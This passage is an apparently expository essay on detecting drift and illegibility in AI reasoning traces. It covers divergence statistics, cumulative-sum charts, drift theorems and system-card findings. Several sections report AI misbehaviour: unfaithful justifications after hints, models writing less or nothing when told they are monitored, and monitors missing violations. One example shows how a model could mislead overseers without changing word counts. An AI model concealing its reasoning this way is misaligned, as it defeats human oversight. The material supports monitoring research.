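The embedding distance ranked examples best on all three tasks. But on two of them, it predicted accuracy for a whole set worse than any other measure did, and worse than assuming accuracy would not change. In one case, a model's accuracy fell from 87.9% on telephone calls to 84.1% on fiction. The prediction from the embedding distance was off by 7.2 points, and the one from the linguistic measures was off by 0.9.

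Chang and colleagues suggest that training the model preserved the order of the distances within a set but changed their scale, so the same distance no longer implied the same chance of an error. A legibility judge could have a similar problem. It might reliably identify the least readable trace at each checkpoint but score every trace lower when the subject becomes more technical, which would lower the average even if the traces were just as readable.

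The experiment doesn't directly compare corpus-level measures with per-trace scores, because even its predictions for whole sets were averages over single examples. The true changes in accuracy were also small, averaging 0.2 to 1.8 points, so modest errors look large as percentages. Still, a single text contains too few words to give reliable word frequencies, and when Chang and colleagues computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each example and the training data, it ranked examples barely better than chance, at 0.50 to 0.53.

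### When a few traces turn to nonsense

Corpus-level measures do badly when the change is severe but rare. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 equally long traces turn into gibberish and the others stay as they were. If N is the distribution of words in the gibberish and ε is its share of the text, the new distribution is Q = (1 − ε)P + εN. Diluting the gibberish with unchanged text dilutes the divergence at least in proportion:

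$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)\le\varepsilon\,\mathrm{JS}(P,N)\le\varepsilon\ \text{bits}$$

With base-2 logarithms, divergence is measured in bits and has a maximum of exactly 1. When ε = 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.001 bits, or 0.0007 nats, however strange the five traces are. Extending Gerlach and colleagues' results to samples of five million words suggests that rare words alone would contribute about 0.02 bits between two samples from an unchanged model.

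The calculation depends on the traces being equally long, but a model that gets stuck may keep writing until it reaches the length limit. If the five traces were 20,000 words each, they would make up 2% of the text and the upper limit would rise to 0.02 bits. A search for words missing from the reference corpus could also find these traces if the gibberish consisted of invented words.

A judge that scores every trace would rank these five lowest. Even if it also wrongly flagged one readable trace in 200, someone would have only about 30 traces to read. But the average score would barely change. If the five fell from 4 to 0 and the rest stayed at 4, it would drop from 4.000 to 3.996. The useful results are the share of traces below a threshold and the lowest-scoring traces.

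Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on its tests of the new models, describes a check of 800 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. A grading model scored only one of them above 2 out of 10 for strange behaviour. In that transcript, the model wrote a malformed tool command and its response then degenerated into gibberish. That one transcript would hardly have changed a word count pooled over all 800.

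### Legibility scores from real models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is the widest published comparison of legibility scores. It covers 14 models, though its results for DeepSeek-R1 turned out to depend on a faulty host. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible than R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible. Legibility also fell as questions got harder, so a developer who tracks an average score could mistake a harder set of prompts for drift.

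Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the model reach its answers. Cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which he took as a sign that the model uses the illegible parts. But cutting a trace short also removes any readable steps that came later, which may account for some of the loss. He discusses three possible origins for such text: hidden messages, leftover tokens that no longer serve a purpose, and accidents of training. The problem with the host makes R1 weak evidence for any of them.

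The study compares 14 finished models and doesn't follow one through training. It does show a practical advantage of per-trace scores, which need no reference corpus and can put models from different developers on one scale.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model released with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Other Claude models summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

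The most notable finding was that the model's reasoning became illegible during long attempts in a few environments (families of training tasks, each with its own rules and grader). The model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, then usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts at it began in readable language and gradually became impossible to understand. Anthropic printed an extreme example, in which hyphens and arrows join card symbols, abbreviations and skull emojis into unbroken strings, with a German curse in the middle. Much of it seems to be private notation for cards and moves. The rubric in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores coverage separately from legibility, so an illegible trace can still get full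 marks for coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every necessary step.

Anthropic also measured legibility with an average. In an automated audit, one model tested another in about 2,900 sessions, and a judge scored each session on several dozen qualities. One of these was "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". The average score for this quality was clearly higher for Mythos 5 than for the three earlier Claude models in the comparison. Mythos 5's reasoning had in general become denser, with more jargon and a telegraphic style, but passages were rarely almost completely illegible. An average is well suited to detecting the general change, but finding the rare illegible passages required reviewing individual transcripts.

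Later reports don't show a steady trend. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, a commentary on that model, quotes Anthropic as having seen some increase in illegible thinking, mostly highly compressed reasoning that was hard to follow in places. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

Those rankings hold within a single card, because Anthropic ran the same audit on every model it compared there. Scores from different cards should not be joined into one series, because between June and September the list of scenarios grew from about 1,450 to 2,100 and the judge changed from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the scenarios. Changing the judge could also shift legibility scores,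 because a model that writes dense reasoning might be better at following it.

### Following a run from checkpoint to checkpoint

Comparing each checkpoint with the one before is the simplest way to monitor a run, but it can miss slow drift. Suppose the word from the opening example climbs from 20 to 50 per million in 30 equal steps. Each step adds only 5 occurrences to a sample of five million words, which is at most 0.35 standard errors even if the occurrences are independent. That is too small a change to detect between consecutive checkpoints, so the first checkpoint should remain the reference throughout the run.

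A cumulative-sum chart makes better use of the series. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for inspecting factory output, where a machine may go slightly out of adjustment and stay that way. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard errors by which checkpoint t exceeds the reference. The chart starts at zero and is updated at each checkpoint:

$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k\big)$$

The allowance k, usually 0.5, keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The chart gives an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold, usually 5. In the invented series below, the expected count is 100 and its standard error is 10.

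| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 112 | 105 | 118 | 97 | 121 | 113 | 109 | 124 |
| z | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

No single count is three standard errors above the reference, but the chart gives an alarm at the eighth checkpoint. The chart takes about 10 checkpoints on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard error, while waiting for a single count to exceed three standard errors takes about 44. If nothing changes, the chart gives a false alarm roughly once in 900 checkpoints. A second chart that uses $-z_t$ detects falls.

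These figures are valid only if the standard errors are right and the reference rate is known precisely. The standard errors should come from resampling whole traces. If clustering within traces multiplied the variance by ten, the standard error would be 32 instead of 10, and a rise of 10 occurrences would fall within the allowance. The reference also needs a much larger sample than later checkpoints. If the first checkpoint's count were one standard error too low, every later checkpoint would seem one standard error too high, and the chart would give an alarm after about ten of them even without drift. With ten times as many traces, the typical error in the reference falls to about 0.3 of a later checkpoint's standard error, which is within the allowance.

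Testing many words also causes false alarms. If a developer compares 20,000 words whose frequency has not changed, about 250 will differ by more than 2.5 standard errors. The clustered version of the opening example would be hard to distinguish from these. To keep the chance of one or more false alarms at 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. For 20,000 words, this raises the threshold to 4.7 standard errors. The unclustered rise of 8.0 standard errors would still pass, but the clustered one would need samples of about 17,000 traces instead of 5,000.

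That standard is stricter than necessary when the aim is to decide which words to look up in context. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false leads instead. The developer sorts the m words by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large by chance, and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

The first i words go on the list. With q = 10%, at most about one in ten of them should be there by chance, provided the tests are independent or related in certain common ways. Alternatively, one can search for words in half of the traces and test the best 20 in the other half. This lowers the threshold to about 3.0 standard errors, but each half has less text.

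Repeated testing over time needs the same care. Separate charts for 20,000 words in each of ten environments would give about 200 false alarms at every checkpoint. Charting a few totals and a short, fixed list of words is more practical, and the developer can search the whole vocabulary only occasionally. If that search finds a new word, the developer can add it to the charts from the next checkpoint on.

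Both kinds of measure should be computed separately for each environment. Suppose the card puzzle supplied 0.5% of the text in training and half of its traces became gibberish. The Jensen-Shannon divergence over the whole run could rise by at most 0.0025 bits, but within the puzzle alone it would be about 0.3 bits if the gibberish shared no words with the earlier traces. Traces also have to be sampled by environment, because a random sample of 5,000 would include only about 25 from the puzzle.

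Separate results also prevent a change in the mixture of tasks from looking like a change in the model. In Anthropic's September card, one classifier monitored training for attempts to find or use login credentials that the model should not have had. It flagged no attempts by Mythos 5.1 in environments that earlier models had also trained on, but it flagged 0.43% of attempts over the full mixture, which included newer environments. Someone who compared only the overall rates of two models could mistake the effect of the new tasks for worse behaviour.

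Putting these parts together, a monitoring procedure could run as follows:

1. Before training, fix the prompts for each environment, the sampling settings, the judge and its instructions, and a list of common words.
2. Draw a large sample from the first checkpoint, keep it as the permanent reference, and use random splits of it to find the baseline spread.
3. At each later checkpoint, draw the same number of traces from every environment. Compute the divergence from the reference, the rates of the listed words, and the share of traces below a legibility threshold.
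4. Put each of these on a cumulative-sum chart, with thresholds set for the total number of charts.
5. Read the lowest-scoring traces from every environment at every checkpoint, whether or not a chart gives an alarm.
6. Every few checkpoints, search the whole vocabulary for changed words, correct for the number of tests, and read the leading words in context.

The developer should also check the judge, because a provider may update the model behind it without changing the model's name. Rescoring the same few hundred traces from the first checkpoint each time would reveal such a change. If their scores change, the judge has changed, and the developer should rescore the stored traces from the earlier checkpoints before continuing the chart.

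## Deciding what a measured divergence means

When the divergence between two checkpoints rises above the baseline spread, the text has changed, but the model may still choose its words as before. A different mix of tasks, longer traces, new formatting or a switch of language can each raise the divergence. A developer should rule these out in that order before concluding that word choice has changed, because the earlier ones affect the later ones. For example, more programming tasks bring longer traces and more code blocks.

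Suppose the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the first checkpoint has reached 0.030 nats, while two samples from an unchanged model differ by at most 0.002. The checks might go as follows:

1. Task mix: compute word frequencies for each task separately and average them with fixed weights. The divergence falls to 0.019.
2. Length: compare windows of equal length from the same positions in the traces. It falls to 0.013.
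3. Formatting: strip out headings, bullet points and bold type, and replace code and formulas with placeholders. It falls to 0.010.
4. Language: compare only the English passages and report the share of other languages separately. It falls to 0.004.
5. Wording: rank the words by their contribution to the remaining 0.004 and read the leading ones in context.

Because the causes overlap, how much each step removes depends on the order of the steps, so every checkpoint needs the same order. The developer also has to recompute the baseline spread at each step, because removing text changes it. Language gets its own step because Chinese words in an English trace have no counterpart in the earlier text. If 0.1% of the words switched to Chinese, the divergence would rise by about 0.0007 nats, almost as much as from all the changes combined in the earlier invented table of words like "wait" and "therefore".

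To see how much the first step can matter, suppose mathematics supplies 80% of the words at the first checkpoint and programming 20%. Programming traces then grow to six times their length while mathematics traces stay as they were, which raises programming's share to 60%. Rates below are invented and are per million words:

| Word | Mathematics, first → later | Programming, first → later | Pooled, first | Pooled, later | Later, at the original weights |
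|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 1,000 → 1,000 | 6,000 → 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| so | 12,000 → 16,000 | 2,000 → 6,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |

The pooled rate of "check" doubles, even though its rate within each task is unchanged. A significance test would still flag the doubling, because with a million words in each sample it is about 26 standard errors if occurrences are independent. Weighting the later rates by the earlier 80/20 task mix gives 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 6,000 = 2,000, the same as the original rate. The same calculation reveals a 40% rise in "so" that pooling had hidden. Reweighting can't correct for tasks that the first checkpoint never attempted, so those should be reported separately.

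### Dense notes and private meanings

Traces may remain easy to read even after a real change in wording. For example, a model might start solving the sausage problem with "ck 38, fish = ck+6 = 44, tot 82", which anyone with the problem in front of them can follow. But if 70% of a checkpoint's words were abbreviations that never occur in the reference, the divergence would be at least 0.34 nats, about half its maximum, however ordinary the other 30% were.

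The opposite case, where the text misleads readers but shows no divergence, is worse for an overseer. A model could swap the meanings of "increase" and "decrease" while using the two words equally often. No word's frequency would change, so the divergence between word counts would be zero. Every sentence would still be fluent, but the reader would misunderstand every one that contains either word.

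A milder example comes from a Llama model that Sullivan and Koller trained on answers alone. In the problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom John's dog and takes 30% off. The model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount and correctly answered $70. All the words are common, and most come from the problem, but $100 is the price of the grooming, not of the dog. Context embeddings might detect such a change of sense if it were frequent, but word counts would not.

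A developer who wants to know whether traces are still readable therefore has to test that separately. Sullivan and Koller proved three theorems that treat drift as a divergence, then tested readability separately in their experiments.

### The three theorems

The theorems concern a model's drift LD, the average KL divergence from human writing to the model. Sullivan and Koller treat reinforcement learning as any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They treat supervised fine-tuning as any sequence of checkpoints whose cross-entropy with the training data never rises.

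The proofs assume that the vocabulary and the lengths of prompts, traces and answers are finite. They also assume that people, the fine-tuning data and every model give each possible pair of trace and answer a probability above zero. Finally, they assume that the answer key is a distribution that gives every answer a probability above zero and is never uniform.

The first theorem puts no limit on drift under reinforcement learning, whatever the starting model. The second gives a finite limit γ for supervised fine-tuning:

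$$\sup \mathrm{LD}\big(\pi_n^{\mathrm{RL}}\big)=\infty,\qquad \sup \mathrm{LD}\big(\pi_n^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)\le\gamma<\infty$$

The proof of the first claim blends the starting model with a second model, which always writes the trace people are least likely to write and then gives the answer most likely to be correct. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls, but the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit.

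Fine-tuning can't do this because the training data include the traces. A model whose cross-entropy with the data never rises must keep assigning some probability to everything in them. If the data were exactly human writing, γ would equal the drift of the starting model. For other data, the formula for γ contains the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the data. This ratio could be extremely large for a long text that people might write but that rarely appears in the data, so γ may be too large to limit drift in practice.

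The third theorem says that a cap on drift always costs some reward. For every cap ε there is a looser cap δ with

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\mathcal R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal R(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the expected reward. The best possible model always gives the likeliest answer. It therefore never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite. Any model with finite drift falls short of it, and blending in a little of the best model raises the reward.

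How much drift a given accuracy requires is another matter. Take one problem with one right answer, which people get right with probability h and the model with probability b. The least possible drift is

$$h\ln\frac hb+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-b}$$

| People's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Least possible drift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.14 nats |
| 90% | 99.9999% | 1.06 nats |
| 1% | 90% | 2.22 nats |

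A model reaches this minimum when it writes as people do, both when they are right and when they are wrong, and differs only in how often it is right. Any one of its traces could therefore have come from a person. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't establish how steeply drift must rise with reward, and that some tasks may need very little drift.

### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

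Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on the GSM8K word problems. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on the answers and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions. They used five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 30 runs.

They then cut every trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models, tuned to follow instructions, read each partial trace without seeing the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Subtracting the score for fine-tuned traces from the score for reinforcement learning traces at each cut gives a curve. The area under the curve is negative when reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow.

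| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Area, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Area, checkpoints of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Area with sibling models as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, checkpoints of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

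Sullivan and Koller explain the exception by what Qwen could already do. Before training, the base models didn't stop after answering and went on to invent further questions. Qwen's first answer was right 41% of the time, and they estimate that about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop there. Llama's first answer was right 6% of the time and Gemma's 2%, so those models had to learn new behaviour. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of learning something new. The results fit this explanation, but three models and one dataset are too few to separate the effect of novelty from the effects of other differences between the models. Training one model on an easy dataset and a hard one would be a cleaner test.

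The guessing score also depends on when a trace reveals its answer. On a problem about Billy selling DVDs to eight customers, the fine-tuned Llama model began calculating at once, while the one trained by reinforcement learning first restated how many customers there were and how many had bought one DVD. A reader who stops halfway through the second trace has seen less of the calculation, although each sentence is clear. Some of the negative area may therefore reflect repetition rather than obscurity. The readers may also find textbook-style solutions easier because they trained on many of them.

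The sibling models in the last two rows are the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. For Llama and Gemma, siblings trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than fine-tuned siblings did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same problems might be a poor monitor. However, the fine-tuned siblings had all learned to imitate the same solutions, which gave them an advantage in understanding each other.

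Word frequencies offer a more direct test of direction. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like ordinary distance in space, so the law of cosines applies. If runs A and B have moved in unrelated directions from their common base model, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(A,B)\approx\mathrm{JS}(A,\text{base})+\mathrm{JS}(B,\text{base})$$

Suppose two runs are each 0.02 nats from the base model, after subtracting the divergence expected by chance. A divergence of 0.04 between the runs would mean that their drift has nothing in common, while 0.01 would mean that most of it is shared. Some drift is probably shared, because the SPAR project found the same stray token in runs with different seeds.

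Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that their models are small and that the drift never became as severe as in some leading models' traces. GSM8K was the only dataset they found that had written solutions and that all three models could learn by both methods. They plan to add more datasets and run their first experiments on the third theorem.

### From drift to monitorability

The paper suggests that developers can't improve monitorability at the frontier without harming performance. That follows only if more drift means less readable traces, which the formal measure doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example of 100 equally common ways to word a solution, a model that uses the clearest one 99.9% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the others has a drift of 6.8 nats. At 99.9999% the drift is 13.6 nats, and it tends to infinity as the model settles on that one clear English solution.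 The earlier model that writes gibberish half the time has a drift of only 0.69 nats. The proof of the first theorem would also work if the model in the blend always wrote the clearest human trace instead of the least likely one.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge a further gap in the third theorem, which is that the required divergence can lie entirely in the answers, with none in the reasoning text. Suppose people write a correct trace but miscopy the final number 2% of the time. If a model writes the same traces and its miscopying rate approaches zero, its drift also tends to infinity, though at one error in a million it is still only 0.18 nats.

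They reply that it still counts as language drift if only the answers change. On a problem that people usually get wrong, most human traces lead to wrong answers. A model that kept writing such traces but followed them with right answers would be using the words to mean something different from what people mean by them.

That is right about a model that keeps the human mixture of traces. But a model can also write the correct reasoning that people seldom produce, as in the last row of the table of least possible drift, and a reader could follow all of it. The reply is stronger for problems that nobody solves except by luck, because there is hardly any correct human reasoning for the model to write more often. The model would need new reasoning, and the theorem doesn't determine whether it would be in plain language, though mathematicians usually publish new proofs in ordinary mathematical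 English.

Sullivan and Koller also cite DeepSeek's result that rewarding a model for staying in one language slightly lowered its performance. This is consistent with the third theorem, but it is weak support because any added reward can make a finite training run less accurate.

Training can also target monitorability without requiring human-like text. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another). They tried this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, for instance through compression or training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Mutual information stays the same if a fixed code replaces every word with another, so a trace could score well on this reward and still diverge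 completely from human writing. It is still unknown whether such training can avoid reducing performance on the hardest tasks, and the third theorem doesn't settle this.

Reasoning text that reads like ordinary human writing can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. After the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Word counts and legibility judges don't test whether a justification is true, so a well-written false one could pass both.

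### What strange wording is for

Suppose that after the checks there is still a real rise in strange wording, such as the "disclaim" and "illusions" in some of OpenAI's traces. The odd words might be useful shorthand that holds intermediate results in fewer tokens. They might also be useless habits that training reinforced because they happened to occur in successful attempts. Or the model may be degenerating, by falling into loops or losing coherence in long traces, and this can persist through training as long as enough attempts recover and earn the reward.

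Sullivan and Koller favour the first explanation for frontier models. They infer from Jose's experiment with shortened traces that models can read their own illegible text. But the cuts may also have removed readable steps, and the faulty server affected some of the data.

As a check, they swapped a model's trace for one of similar length from a different problem. The probability of the original answer fell for every model, by 0.69 on average in one Llama run, so the models clearly use their traces. But a trace from another problem contains the wrong numbers, so the test can't show whether odd phrasing helps.

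To find out, a developer has to change the odd passages and leave everything else alone. There are three useful edits, after each of which the model continues from the edited trace. The developer can delete the passage, replace it with neutral filler of the same length, or restate it in plain English. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of accuracy:

| Explanation | Deleted | Replaced with filler | Restated plainly |
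|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | falls | falls | about the same |
| Extra computing time | falls | about the same | about the same |
| Leftover | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Degeneration | same or higher | same or higher | nothing to restate |

The second row covers the case where a model benefits from having more tokens to compute with, whatever those tokens are. Restating a passage only works if someone can decode it, so if accuracy falls after a restatement, the translation may have been bad.

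Any edit can disrupt a model's reasoning, so the developer should make the same edits to ordinary passages of similar length and position as a control. Suppose that deleting odd passages from 1,000 traces changes 60 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. If deleting ordinary passages lowers accuracy by 9 points, the odd passages matter, but less than ordinary text does.

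The developer can also run a quicker test that needs no editing, comparing how often the odd words occur in right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Shorthand should be more common in the right attempts, degeneration in the wrong ones, and leftovers about equally common in both. GRPO also compares attempts at the same problem during training, so the result suggests whether the next updates will make a word more or less frequent. The test shows only a correlation, because a useless word may accompany a good method. The developer can then run the editing test on the few words that matter most.

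### OpenAI's study of its own models

Traces can become less useful to overseers for reasons unrelated to wording. In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the system card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In November, the Russian outlet Инк reported that OpenAI had found its models increasingly able, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, to solve hard problems without writing out the steps.

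*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It uses two proxies for monitorability, which are how well a model reasons without a written trace and how well it can shape its trace on request (controllability). Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

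Pachocki and his co-authors don't name strange wording among the causes of the decline in their summary, and neither proxy measures it. They call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI has seen no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Strange wording could still contribute to the decline, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on it.

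The finding about reinforcement learning contrasts with an earlier one. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests from March 2026 in which models were told, for example, to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the trace. Most of the 13 or more models complied less than 10% of the time, and outcome-based training cut compliance by more than a factor of ten. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the model or the training tasks.

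Controllability has since risen sharply. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives controllability rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Being able to control a trace doesn't prove an intention to deceive. According to Инк, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

A model that can control its reasoning text could keep its wording ordinary and leave out whatever a monitor is looking for, and the measured divergence from human writing would barely change. It could also write no reasoning at all. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning, and that some of its successful simulated attacks contained tool calls but no reasoning. Empty traces add no words to a frequency count, so a developer should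 track their share alongside every corpus-level measure.

A monitor can perform worse when it reads more of the trace. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.
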